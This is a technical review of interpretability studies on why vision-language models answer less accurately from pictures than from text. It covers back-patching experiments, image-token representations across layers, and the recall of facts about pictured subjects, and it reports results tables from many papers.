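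*When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?* (late 2026) challenged back-patching using fixed layers and a stronger control, though it tested two-hop questions. It compared inserting a prompt's own late state with inserting, as a control, the late state of another prompt that has a different answer. After trying 78 combinations of layers, it retested the best two. The table shows how many percentage points better the prompt's own state did than the control.

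| Layers | First run | Second run | Third run, original questions | Third run, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 13 | 7.7 | 2.8 | 7.6 | 8.6 |
| 19 to 10 | 1.4 | 8.8 | 1.4 | −1.0 |

Copying from layer 16 to layer 13 was better than the control every time, so the effect is probably real. But the best combination in one run was not the best in the next, and the paper concludes that effects of this size do not reliably show where a model computes the second hop. The results show that the benefit can be much smaller without a separate search for each question. They don't contradict the results for ambiguous words, which come from a different task and from patching a different position.

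Other comparisons suggest that the content of a later state is useful in itself. *Write Back the Δ* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used one fixed pair of layers for all text and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. In Gemma 3 4B, adding a later state to an earlier layer lowered perplexity from 23.7 to 22.8, while adding the earlier layer's own state raised it to 23.9. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) tested models that take images and controlled for extra computation by also back-patching text tokens, which should gain little from having their later states available earlier. Back-patching the image tokens helped more in most settings, but not all.

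### Other reasons why models ignore context

The experiments support the claim that some wrong answers occur because a word's meaning settles too late. They don't show what share of errors this explains, and the share may differ between the three sets. With renamed capitals, for example, the model may answer "Cairo" because the association it learned in training is stronger than the new information, even if the new information arrived in time.

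Context can also fail to influence an answer after the model has represented it well. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave four open models long sequences of unrelated words. Each word stood for a location on a hidden grid or line, and in most cases the sequence moved from one neighbour to the next. After enough words, the models' hidden states reflected this layout. The models could usually name a valid next word when the sequence was part of their own reply. They struggled when the sequence was in the user's message and they had to answer after a few formatting tokens, although their hidden states reflected the layout about equally well in both cases.

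The researchers call such a representation "inert", meaning it can be detected but the model does not use it for the task. Late formation could be one reason. The researchers chose the sequence length by how well the last and third-to-last layers reflected the layout, and later positions may hardly read those layers. The models did much better on a related task when the prompt stated each word's place on the grid. The researchers suggest that making the representations available to earlier layers might help, but they did not test this.

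*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) describes the original error with "bank", a 2025 conversation in which Gemini 2.5 Flash advised against wearing sandals to a river bank and then said that the bank very likely had an ATM. Mozer and colleagues note that the model sometimes answered correctly and that newer, more powerful models are much less susceptible to the error. They still see it as a sign of a basic limit of transformers. Written reasoning can get around this limit, but they argue that a model should not need it for an inference people make automatically. Their paper has no new measurements of the reading window, so it does not show whether newer models settle a word's meaning in earlier layers or read it in later ones.

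## Image tokens that come to resemble text only in late layers

Vision-language models often do worse on a question about a picture than on the same question about a written version of it. Qwen2-VL 7B, an open model from Alibaba, counted an item correctly 79 percent of the time in lists of words, such as "car flower banana", and 71 percent of the time in pictures of such objects. Google's Gemma 3 12B scored 89 percent with words and 73 percent with pictures. According to *Same Task, Different Circuits*, which reports these figures, part of the gap arises because the states of image tokens come to resemble those of text only in late layers, after the question tokens have taken information from them.

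In the "bank" example, the model had to settle the meaning of one word in time. The claim that image tokens form too late covers a whole image, and it depends on whether resemblance to text shows that those tokens are ready for use. Several studies from 2026 found usable meaning in image tokens much earlier, in some cases before the language model's first layer.

### The same tasks as text and as pictures

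In most vision-language models, a separate network called the vision encoder turns patches of a picture into vectors. A small adapter converts these into image tokens, which are vectors the language model accepts, and they pass through its layers alongside the words of the prompt. A word enters the first layer as the same vector in every sentence, but an image token may already contain information from other parts of the picture because it has passed through the encoder's layers.

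The timing explanation comes from a study that used five tasks, each with a text version and a picture version. The model had to count objects, solve a sum such as 56 + 14, name the colour of an object in a given position (such as third from the left), recall a fact about a person or landmark, or judge whether a scene was happy, sad or neutral. The study tested Qwen2-VL 7B, Gemma 3 12B and Mistral's Pixtral 12B. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with text before the slash and pictures after it.

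| Model | Counting | Arithmetic | Colour ordering | Factual recall | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 79.3 / 70.9 | 99.2 / 67.6 | 86.8 / 74.2 | 73.5 / 68.1 | 97.4 / 92.6 |
| Pixtral 12B | 49.3 / 66.1 | 25.7 / 22.7 | 77.4 / 80.6 | 83.4 / 45.0 | 98.3 / 69.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 89.3 / 73.4 | 99.0 / 87.5 | 76.1 / 46.0 | 80.7 / 66.5 | 98.7 / 92.6 |

Text was easier in 13 of the 15 cases. The exceptions are counting and colour ordering in Pixtral, which did better with pictures.

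### Where the two versions differ inside the model

To locate the difference, the researchers looked for the circuit behind each version of each task, meaning a small set of components that can do the task alone. Each component was one attention head or one MLP neuron at one position. Patching every component separately would have taken too long, so they used gradients to estimate how much the answer would change if a component's activation were replaced with the one from a prompt with a different answer. They kept the components with the largest estimated effects.

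They then tested each circuit by giving every component outside it the activation from the other prompt. Let $\mathrm{LD}$ be the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the other prompt's answer. The faithfulness of a circuit is

$$F = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{circuit}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{none}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{full}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{none}}}$$

where "full" is the untouched model and "none" is the model with every component replaced. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model. For each task, the researchers took the smallest circuit that scored above 0.8. On average, it contained 7 percent of the components for text and 15 percent for pictures.

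The text and picture circuits shared only about 18 percent of their components. The overlap was close to zero at the data positions (the picture or the list of words), 12 percent at the question positions, and 38 percent at the last position, where the model produces the answer.

Different components can still do the same job, so the researchers also swapped parts between the two circuits. Swapping the parts that process the question or produce the answer hardly reduced faithfulness, but swapping the parts that process the data reduced it to the level of randomly chosen components. Some of that loss may come from the method, since no word corresponds to a particular image patch and the swapped components had to act at every data position. The contrast is still large enough to suggest that the two versions differ mainly in how the model handles the picture or the list, though it doesn't show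 that the model handles pictures worse, or late.

### Measuring resemblance to text

The evidence for lateness comes from comparing each picture with its written version. At layer $l$, let $v_i^l$ be the state of image token $i$ and $t_j^l$ the state of token $j$ in the matching text. The researchers found the most similar text token for each image token and averaged the result over all image tokens $I$:

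$$S_l = \frac{1}{|I|} \sum_{i \in I} \max_{j} \cos\left(v_i^l,\, t_j^l\right)$$

The image tokens' similarity to text rose gradually with depth, and generally reached its higher values only after the layers in which information from the image had moved to later positions. The researchers concluded that information passes from the image states to the question before those states resemble text.

Gemma does not fit this pattern well. Its image states were similar to text through most of its layers, yet its accuracy was 6 to 30 points lower on pictures than on text. States may also become more alike in upper layers for reasons unrelated to their content. Comparing each picture with the text of an unrelated prompt would show how much of the rise in similarity depends on the picture's content.

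### The gain from back-patching and its controls

If image states take on a useful form too late, copying later states into earlier layers should help. The researchers did this for all image tokens at once, using states from one, three or five neighbouring layers. Accuracy on images rose by 4.6 points on average, closing about 32 percent of the gap with accuracy on text. The gain varied widely. Pixtral improved by 17.8 points on sentiment but only 2.4 on factual recall, where its gap was 38 points.

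The researchers chose one combination of layers for each model and task, which is a stricter test than the two-hop experiments, where the combination could differ for every question. But they reported the best of many combinations and do not mention checking their choice on a separate set of questions. For Qwen2-VL 7B, which has 28 layers, the search they describe covers 585 combinations.

Luck could account for part of these gains, as a rough calculation shows. If a patch changes 5 percent of the answers to the 383 counting pictures, and each change is equally likely to help or hurt, the net effect has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{19} \approx 4.4$ answers, or 1.1 points. The best of 585 independent combinations would then show a gain of about 3.5 points by chance. The true figure is lower because neighbouring layers give similar results, so the combinations are not fully independent,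 but more than half of the 15 reported gains were below 3 points. The results on VQAv2, a standard test with photographs, are better evidence because luck would add much less over its 3,000 questions. The three models gained 3.2, 4.0 and 4.6 points there.

The best layers to copy from were not always late ones. The paper describes a search that copied from the upper half of the model to the lower half, but several of the best combinations it reports fall outside that range. For arithmetic in Qwen2-VL 7B, copying from layer 11 to layer 7 worked best. These layers are only four apart and both in the lower half of the model, so this result only weakly supports the idea that the useful form appears near the top.

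To control for the extra processing that back-patching adds, the researchers also back-patched the text versions. The gains were smaller than for pictures in about 79 percent of cases. But the text versions often had little room to improve. All three models scored above 97 percent on sentiment with text, and two scored 99 percent on arithmetic, so smaller gains on those tasks were almost inevitable, whatever caused the improvement on pictures. For factual recall in Qwen2-VL and Gemma, the text versions gained more than the pictures in over half the combinations.

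Repeating the back-patch lowered accuracy in all but one of the 15 cases, so more processing doesn't always help. The researchers think that repeated patching produces states too unlike those the model saw in training. Pixtral gained 4.0 points from back-patching on colour ordering, where it already did better with pictures than with text, so a deficit relative to text can't be the whole reason back-patching works. The frozen version of back-patching that Lepori and colleagues used for ambiguous words, which prevents further processing of the copied state, would be a better control than text prompts.

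### Image tokens that start out like middle-layer text

The similarity measure $S_l$ compares image and text states at the same layer, which can mislead if the two start at different stages of processing. Suppose an image token showing a clock enters the first layer already resembling the state that the word "clock" normally reaches at layer 8. If the image token does not change, its similarity to the word will be low at first and high at layer 8, because the word's state has changed. The image's meaning would appear to form late, although it was there from the start.

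In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) found evidence of such a head start. They ran about three million short image descriptions through each language model and stored states of individual words at several layers. For each image token, they then looked up the five most similar stored states from any layer. They used GPT-5 to judge whether at least one of the five words fitted the picture, and its judgements matched human ones in 84 percent of cases.

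Across 15 vision-language models and all the layers examined, 68 percent of image tokens had a fitting word among the five. The logit lens found one for only 24 percent, and the tuned lens did no better in most of the models where the researchers tried it. Studies that rely on these older methods could therefore conclude that image tokens become meaningful in much later layers than they do. At the input, image tokens were usually most similar to word states from middle layers, often layer 8 or 16, rather than to the words' raw vectors.

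This resemblance does not show that a model uses the information, and Krojer and colleagues did not test whether it affects answers. The resemblance also varies between models. In Qwen2-VL 7B, image tokens at the input were closest to word states from layer 4, only a few layers ahead. From the first layer on, they mostly matched word states at their own depth.

In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) tested whether text and images align at a single layer of Gemma 3 4B. They adjusted the pixels of a grey image until its states at that layer pointed in a similar direction to the state of a word such as "Jupiter". They then asked GPT-5, which had played no part in the adjustment, what the image showed. When the question named the category, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals and 70 percent of the seasons in images made using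 layer 1. Without that hint, it reliably recognised only animals.

The experiment can show that some image produces a state like the word's, but ordinary photographs of the same thing might not. If it finds no such image, the search may simply have gone wrong. The results may disagree with $S_l$ partly because Wybitul and colleagues first subtracted the average text state and a neutral image state. Without this step, differences from text that all images share can hide a match in content.

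### Feeding the picture in at a later layer

If image tokens already match the middle layers, the lowest layers may add little. In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) trained versions of LLaVA-1.5 7B, an open vision-language model, in which image tokens skip the first layers. The table shows average scores on all the tests and on those that require locating objects in a picture.

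| Image tokens enter at | All tests | Locating objects |
|---|---|---|
| The first layer (original model) | 52.7 | 54.0 |
| Layer 4 | 53.2 | 56.4 |
| Layer 6 | 52.9 | 56.0 |
| Layer 8 | 51.9 | 52.7 |
| Layer 10 | 51.3 | 52.0 |

Skipping up to six layers did no harm and even helped the model locate objects, which suggests that the model doesn't need those layers to work out what the picture shows. But the researchers retrained the model for each entry point, so later layers could have learned to do some of what the skipped layers did. Consistent with this, the right object names emerged more gradually over the remaining layers.

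Other results in the same paper show that the language model processes pictures further. When Fan and colleagues trained a version in which attention no longer updated the image tokens, the score for locating objects fell from 54.0 to 37.2, while scores for general questions did not change. They also compared image tokens on an object with the model's raw word vectors. The object's name was among the closest matches for only about 2 percent of these tokens at the input, but for around 10 percent after layer 7. An object's identity may therefore be available in some tokens from the start and become clearer in others later, while its exact location depends more on the language model's layers.

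### Whether image states change on the way up

A stronger claim is that the language model barely changes image tokens. Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, recorded image states after layers 2 to 4 of PaliGemma 3B, an 18-layer model from Google, and inserted them into the last three layers. The table gives the average KL divergence between the output probabilities before and after the insertion, for PaliGemma and two other models. Zero means the probabilities did not change.

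| Model | Early image states moved to the last three layers | Early text states moved to the last three layers |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 3B | 0.20 | 34.23 |
| PaliGemma 2 10B | 0.28 | 40.89 |
| Qwen2-VL 2B | 0.01 | 11.36 |

The researchers conclude that image states are complete early and that the model retrieves them late. They cite Krojer and colleagues in support.

The comparison with text is unfair, however, because the text tokens include the last position, from which the model produces its answer. Replacing that position's state near the end discards almost everything the model has computed for the answer. Image tokens affect the output only if another position attends to them after the replacement, which may no longer happen with three layers left. If it doesn't, any replacement would have little effect, however much the image states had changed. Inserting states from a different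 picture would test this. When Shanbhag and colleagues instead moved the early image states into the middle layers of PaliGemma 3B, the divergence was 0.89, which suggests that the layers in between had made some difference.

They also found that image states in PaliGemma 3B point in nearly the same direction from one layer to the next, especially in the lower half. This may be partly because the states are long vectors, and an update of a given size turns a long vector less than a short one. If the state is ten times as long as the update, the update can turn it by at most about 6 degrees. Both Krojer and colleagues and Fan and colleagues found that image tokens have much longer vectors than text tokens. When Fan and colleagues shrank the image vectors to a hundredth of their length, the early layers changed them about as much as they changed text tokens, and the model understood pictures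 less well.

Krojer and colleagues found that image tokens changed little across layers in models where they had trained only the adapter and left the language model as it was. But in Qwen2-VL 7B, whose developers also trained the language model on images, the average similarity of an image token to its own input state fell from 0.96 in the first layers to 0.10 in the last. Qwen2-VL 7B is one of the three models in the back-patching study, so for that model at least, the rise in $S_l$ can't come only from changes in the text representations.

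The states of image tokens can also depend on the question, but only if the question comes before the image. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (Song, Lepori and Pavlick, 2026) tested this order in Qwen2.5-VL 7B and InternVL3 8B. A probe could tell from the states of an object's image tokens whether the question was about that object, with accuracy near chance in early layers and highest in middle to late layers.

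The researchers turned this signal into a vector and added it to the tokens of other objects. This could make the model include a blue cross when counting green shapes and answer "2" instead of "1". The method changed about 60 percent of answers in the counting task and nearly all answers in two other tasks.

In later layers, the tokens of the object in question also came to represent its colour and shape more strongly. When Song and colleagues froze those tokens from a chosen layer onwards, the model became less confident in the right colour, even when they froze them only in the last layers. So image tokens can still change in the last layers in ways that affect the output. However, the drop in confidence does not show that the model would have answered wrongly.

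### The reading window depends on the task

Whether late changes to the image tokens matter depends on when other positions stop taking information from them. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) measured this in Qwen3-VL 4B in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, using pairs of pictures that have different right answers to the same question. They gave the model one picture but replaced the question tokens' states in every layer with those recorded for the other picture. If the answer followed the second picture, the model was relying on information already in the question tokens. The table shows how often the answer followed the second picture.

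| Task | Simple shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | 0% | 3% |
| Saying how two objects are placed relative to each other | 98% | 91% |
| Saying where in the picture an object is | 0% | 90% |

When the model named an object, the last position read the image tokens directly, and replacing their states at any single layer, even a late one, changed the answer. When the model identified the relation between two objects, the question tokens read the image tokens in the middle layers, and the last position then read the question tokens. Replacing the image states after that transfer had no effect. When the prompt listed the possible answers, naming an object also depended on the question tokens.

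An image representation that forms in the upper layers could therefore still help the model name an object but would come too late for a question about spatial relations. If this delay were the main cause of image errors, back-patching should help most with spatial tasks. But in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, colour ordering gained only 0.6 to 4.0 points, less than sentiment in each of the three models. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks differ between the studies.

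Image information can pass through the question tokens only if the question comes after the image. In the prompts of Song and colleagues, the question came first, so its tokens could not carry any information about the image. Later positions had to get that information directly from the image tokens, which may be why changes in the last layers still had an effect in that study.

Salazar and colleagues also found that attention knockout can miss a reading window that the model normally uses. When they blocked the last position from reading the image tokens, accuracy fell by at most 1.5 points on any task. This was true even for naming objects, where the model normally reads the image tokens directly, because it switched to the information in the question tokens.

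### Formed late, or early but not yet readable

These results may mean that the model forms the meaning of a picture late. In this interpretation, the encoder supplies visual details, the language model gradually turns them into a representation of what the picture shows, and the question tokens use that representation before it is complete. This would explain why copying states from later layers into earlier ones helps, and why the model locates objects poorly when attention cannot update its image tokens.

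The other reading is that image tokens carry meaning from the start, but in a form that the lowest text layers do not yet use. Image tokens would then resemble words that the model has already processed for several layers, and the question would have to reach a similar stage before the two could interact well. Back-patching might help because the layers in between convert that meaning into a form that is easier to use. This reading better explains why a model can skip its first layers for image tokens and why older lenses find so little meaning in those tokens.

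The two interpretations imply different remedies. If the meaning forms late, the model needs to process images sooner or for longer. If the meaning is already there but in a form the model can't read, a better adapter or a later entry point could be enough, without extra layers.

How early information becomes available in image tokens probably depends on the kind of information. An object's identity, its colour and printed words seem to be available early in at least some tokens. Relations between objects and relevance to a question seem to require more processing by the language model. We can't tell from this distinction when a pictured person becomes recognisable enough for the model to recall facts about them, or when a harmful image triggers a refusal.

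Probes could help distinguish the two interpretations for the five paired tasks. If a probe could decode the number of bananas from the image tokens as accurately at the input as at layer 20, but copying states from layer 20 still improved the model's count, the problem would be the form of the information. If the probe succeeded only in the upper layers, the count itself would form late.

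## Pictured things recognised too late to recall facts about them

Suppose a vision-language model is shown a picture of the Perito Moreno Glacier and asked which country the glacier is in. This is a two-hop question, because the model must recognise the glacier and then recall that it is in Argentina. If the question names the glacier, the model only has to recall the country. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) propose that many models do worse with pictures than with names because they recognise the pictured subject only after the layers that could have supplied the fact.

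When a text question asks which country a named glacier is in, early MLPs retrieve stored facts at the glacier's name, and later layers pass the country to the last position. When a picture replaces the name, the same MLPs process the image tokens, but they cannot retrieve the facts if those tokens do not yet identify the glacier in a form the MLPs can use. A model that recognises the glacier only in its middle layers may fail in the same way as the small transformers that needed a fact stored only in their lower layers.

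### Comparing pictures with names

To measure the problem, Venhoff and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 15,000 questions about pictures from Wikipedia. Each model first had to name the main subject of a picture. If it could not, the researchers dropped the question for that model, so that failures of recognition would not count as failures of recall. They continued until each model had answered 1,000 questions. They then gave the same questions, with the subject's name in place of the picture, to the text-only language model that the vision-language model was built from. Models trained on images from the start have no text-only original, so the researchers compared those models' own answers to the two versions of the questions.

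| Model | Correct with the name | Correct with the picture |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41% | 23% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44% | 28% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% | 19% |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 68% | 56% |
| Pixtral-12B | 41% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30% | 28% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49% | 53% |

Of the 14 models tested, 11 did worse with pictures. The gap was largest in the LLaVA models, which connect an existing vision encoder to an existing language model with relatively little further training. Pixtral-Large-124B still lost 12 points despite its size. Some of the smaller gaps, such as the 2-point gap for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, could be due to chance.

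The recognition test removed about 24 percent of the pictures for Pixtral-12B. When the researchers checked 100 of these, few of the answers were completely wrong. More often, the model had given a variant of the right name or an answer that was too vague, such as the county instead of the town.

Comparison with a text-only original is imperfect because training on images can also change the facts stored in a model. A LLaVA model might have lost facts, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B might have gained some that its original lacked. In *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by giving the same vision-language model both versions of each question. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 45 percent of questions correctly when given the subject's name and 28 percent when given a picture of a subject it could identify,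 so lost facts cannot be the main cause of its gap.

### Which layers supply the facts

To find the parts of each model that matter for recall, Venhoff and colleagues used attribution patching, which estimates the effects of activation patching from gradients, as in the search for text and picture circuits. They ran a question once normally and once with random noise added to the tokens that identify the subject, either the name or the image. They then measured the divergence $L$ between the two predictions. For the output $H$ of one attention or MLP sublayer at position $t$, the score is

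$$a(t) = \left| \sum_d \frac{\partial L}{\partial H_d^{\text{noisy}}(t)} \left( H_d^{\text{normal}}(t) - H_d^{\text{noisy}}(t) \right) \right|$$

where $d$ runs over the components of the vector. The score is high if the noise changed the sublayer's output considerably and the prediction is sensitive to that change.

In the text-only models, early sublayers had high scores at the subject's name, and middle to late sublayers had high scores at the last position. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B showed both groups with pictures as well, but the three LLaVA models tested showed only the middle to late group. This test used only questions that the models had answered correctly, so the LLaVA models can recall some facts without the early layers, though this late route seems to be less reliable.

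Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*. They traced the recall of facts about pictured things in LLaVA-7B to MLPs in layers 1 to 4. For text questions in the language model that LLaVA was built on, they traced recall to layers 4 to 7. They replaced a phrase such as "this place" in the question with the name of another place, then restored the original activations layer by layer. But restoring an early layer may just undo the replacement, so that the model uses the picture again. The layers they identified may therefore be where the wording of the question takes effect, rather than where the model looks up the fact. They could also insert new facts by editing these MLPs, but a successful edit does not prove that the model normally finds the fact there.

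### Late recognition or late reading

Venhoff and colleagues next trained probes at each layer to tell which of 50 kinds of object a picture showed. In the LLaVA models, the probes did poorly in early layers and improved sharply in the middle to late ones. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they were accurate from the earliest layers.

The probes read the average state over the question tokens, not the image tokens. A low score at layer 8 therefore shows that the object's identity has not reached the question tokens, although the image tokens may already contain it. The scores would follow the same curve across layers if the model recognised the object late or if it recognised the object early but passed its identity to the question tokens late.

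The high early scores are more informative. If the question's tokens reflect the object's identity after the first layers, the image tokens must have held it almost from the input. The wording of a question could also give away the object, but that would have helped the LLaVA probes too. Even Gemma may take longer to recognise one particular glacier, though, because that is harder than telling 50 kinds of object apart.

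Cohen and colleagues ran LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 32 layers, on one picture and replaced the states of all image tokens at one layer with those from another picture. When they did this at any layer up to 14, the model always named the subject of the second picture. From about layer 20 on, it named the subject of the first, so by that layer it had already copied the identity from the image tokens to the question tokens. In two LLaVA-MORE models with different vision encoders, the switch came at layers 17 and 24.

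This shows when the identity leaves the image tokens, but it could have formed there earlier. To check, the researchers froze the image tokens from a chosen layer up to about layer 20. Even with the tokens frozen from the input, one LLaVA-MORE model still named almost half of the subjects it normally recognised, and the other named over 30 percent. For these subjects, the vision encoder had already provided enough information for the language model to name them without first updating the image tokens.

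If late recognition caused the recall failures, recall should suffer less for subjects the model can identify early. The table compares subjects for which freezing before layer 5 preserved the right name with subjects that needed more layers.

| Model and subjects | Correct with the name | Correct with the picture | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE with CLIP encoder, early | 44.2% | 26.0% | 18.2 |
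| LLaVA-MORE with CLIP encoder, late | 34.7% | 19.2% | 15.4 |
| LLaVA-MORE with SigLIP encoder, early | 41.7% | 23.4% | 18.3 |
| LLaVA-MORE with SigLIP encoder, late | 33.8% | 16.8% | 17.0 |

The drop was no smaller for subjects identified early. The models score higher on these subjects when given their names, so their scores can fall further, and the loss was slightly smaller as a share of the score with names. But that difference is far too small for early recognition alone to solve the problem. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the identity is available early but does not reach the question's positions until the middle layers. This also fits the probes, which detected the identity late at those positions.

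### Too few layers, or the wrong ones

According to Cohen and colleagues, a model uses so many layers to process the picture that too few remain to recall the fact. One sign they cite is that models asked for a pictured person's spouse or parent often named the pictured person instead. Models make a similar mistake on two-hop questions in text, where competition between the two names could also explain it.

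Venhoff and colleagues instead emphasise which layers store the facts. Having ten layers left helps little if none of them stores the glacier's country. The two accounts differ on whether adding layers at the top would help. Cohen and colleagues found a drop of 12 points in the deeper LLaVA-1.6-34B and 18 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. This fits their account, but the models also differ in training and underlying language model.

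The two accounts may be nearly equivalent in some models. LLaVA-1.5-7B is based on Llama 2 7B, in which the earlier logit-flow study found general features of people mostly in layers 7 to 20. If a person's identity reaches the question tokens only around layer 20, most of those layers have already run, and only about 12 of the model's layers remain.

Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, tested models on questions about subjects that were either named or pictured. They kept only questions where the model could identify the subject and answer correctly when given both its name and its picture. Across the models, accuracy was 85 percent with names and 42 percent with pictures. In a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model, the logit lens showed that the chosen answer gained probability later in failures than in successes. Late recognition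 would produce this delay, but low-confidence answers also tend to emerge later, whatever the reason for the low confidence.

### Inserting the missing facts

Venhoff and colleagues tested whether the early MLPs are the missing step. For each of the three LLaVA models, they took 100 questions that the model got wrong from the picture but its text-only original got right from the name. They recorded the outputs of the original's early MLPs at the subject's name and inserted them into the vision-language model. No position in the picture corresponds to the name, so they used gradients to find the position where the insertion would most favour the original's answer. This corrected 35 percent of the errors on average, compared with 16 percent for inserting the same outputs at random positions and 13 percent for back-patching the image tokens.

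The 35 percent is probably an overestimate, because the method chooses the position using the text model's answer, which was always right on these questions, and because the researchers reported the range of layers that worked best. Also, the inserted outputs may already contain "Argentina". The success of the insertions shows that the later layers can use the fact once they have it, but not why the early layers failed to supply it. Late recognition could cause that failure, but so could image tokens in a form that the MLPs cannot read. The researchers found that image tokens in LLaVA models enter the language model nearly at right angles to its word vectors, and they blame this misalignment as well as a lack of depth.

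If the only problem were that image tokens take their useful form too late, back-patching should have done much better than random placement. However, random placement also gives the model the facts, so it is not a neutral control. The difference between the two results is also small enough to be chance.

The choice of layers put back-patching at a further disadvantage, so the experiment is not a good test of what would happen if a finished identity reached the first few layers. In LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-MORE, the researchers copied states from layers 6 to 16 into layers 1 to 11. Their probes could read much of the identity only in the middle to late layers, so many of the copied states may have come from too early. In the 40-layer LLaVA-1.5-13B, they copied from layers 27 to 37 into layers 13 to 23, which are above the early MLPs that the copied states were supposed to reach.

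*Same Task, Different Circuits* searched over many combinations of layers, but back-patching improved factual recall by only 0.3 to 2.4 points, less than it improved most other tasks. The paper suggests that the question's token positions may need more processing to identify the subject. If so, late reading is a better explanation than late formation in the image tokens.

### Writing the name first

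A model can also return the identity to the first layer by writing it down. Venhoff and colleagues repeated their benchmark with a chain-of-thought prompt that told the model to describe the picture, identify the subject, summarise what it knew and then answer. The text-only models also reasoned before answering. In the table, the gap is the score with names minus the score with pictures, so a negative number means the model did better with pictures.

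| Model | Correct with the picture, before and after | Gap in points, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 23% → 28% | 18 → 18 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 28% → 37% | 16 → 8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 19% → 18% | 11 → 17 |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 56% → 71% | 12 → 1 |
| Pixtral-12B | 36% → 48% | 5 → −3 |
| GPT-4o | 73% → 79% | 4 → 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28% → 43% | 2 → −8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40% → 46% | 0 → −5 |

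Reasoning closed or nearly closed the gap in the Pixtral models and GPT-4o. LLaVA-1.5-7B got slightly worse, which the researchers attribute to less structured responses. LLaVA-MORE-8B improved by 5 points, but so did its text-only original.

These gains do not measure late recognition alone. Gemma-3-12B had no gap, yet it gained 6 points with pictures and only 1 with names. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 15 points, far more than its original gap. The picture prompt asked for more steps and slightly longer reasoning than the text prompt, which may have helped. Reasoning can also improve recall without any picture. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, a 2026 study of factual recall, describes text-only models that have stored a fact but can produce it only after reasoning.

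### What large-scale image training changes

Qwen2.5-VL had multimodal training on more than 4 trillion tokens, and Gemma 3 learned from images from the start. Venhoff and colleagues think this is why these models' image tokens can use the early MLPs. Cohen and colleagues also found the smallest drop, 4 points, in Qwen2-VL, whose developers trained the vision encoder too. But these models differ from LLaVA in many ways, and neither study varied only the amount of training.

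Two studies of Gemma-3-12B differ on whether it recalls fewer facts from pictures than from names. *Same Task, Different Circuits* found that it does, and that the similarity of its image tokens to text increased with depth. Venhoff and colleagues found that the model recognised pictured things early, and they found no gap in recall. Part of the difference may arise because they removed pictures that the model could not recognise. The measurements also differ. A probe can succeed with any consistent pattern that separates the objects, whereas the similarity measure requires image tokens to point in the same direction as words. Gemma may have learned to look up facts from image tokens that do not yet resemble text.

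A model can also score equally with pictures and names while getting different questions right. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma-3-12B and three other models in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*. On 13 to 21 percent of questions, a model recognised the pictured subject but answered correctly only when the question included the name. They did not count questions that a model answered correctly only in the picture version, so the overall scores could still be equal. Their recognition test was also easier, since the model only had to accept the right name and reject three wrong ones.

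Resemblance to text may matter more when a model has to connect a picture with something it has read. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, gave models a false statement, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, and then asked about the tower by name or with a picture. They used only subjects the model recognised and facts it could recall. When asked which country a building was in, Gemma-3-12B gave the answer it had learned in training 2 percent of the time when the building was named and 83 percent of the time when it was shown in a picture. The larger Gemma-3-27B almost always followed the false statement in both cases.

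When the subject was named, attention in the early layers connected it to the false statement and weakened the MLPs that would have supplied the learned fact. This hardly happened when the subject was pictured. The MLPs at the image tokens still supplied the fact, so Gemma had recognised the building in time to recall its country, but apparently too late to match it to the name in the text.

Paraselli and colleagues then back-patched image tokens from later layers into the first layer, which brought the answers close to those for names. This supports their explanation, but damaging the image tokens could have the same effect, because a model that no longer recognised the building would also have to rely on the text. Chain of thought did not reliably help. In Ministral-3-8B, it made learned answers much rarer with both names and pictures, but the difference between the two remained about 30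 points.

### Newer models

Stronger models still answer less accurately from pictures than from names, but recent tests suggest that more of this gap comes from failures of recognition. In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), replacing the name of a cultural item with a picture lowered accuracy by about 8 to 28 points, with the largest drop for GPT-5.2. Larger models also improved more at describing such items than at recognising them. From the 4B to the 27B version of Gemma 3, description improved by about 29 points and recognition by about 11. A model can therefore learn many more facts without being able to recall them from a picture.

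*Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that reason at length before answering, including versions of Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4. In 76 percent of the wrong answers, the model had mistaken the pictured subject for something else. Telling the model the subject's name corrected 85 percent of these answers. In most of the other wrong answers, the model had already identified the subject in its written reasoning, so late recognition is an unlikely cause. The test does not show whether these models would recognise a subject in time if they had to answer immediately.

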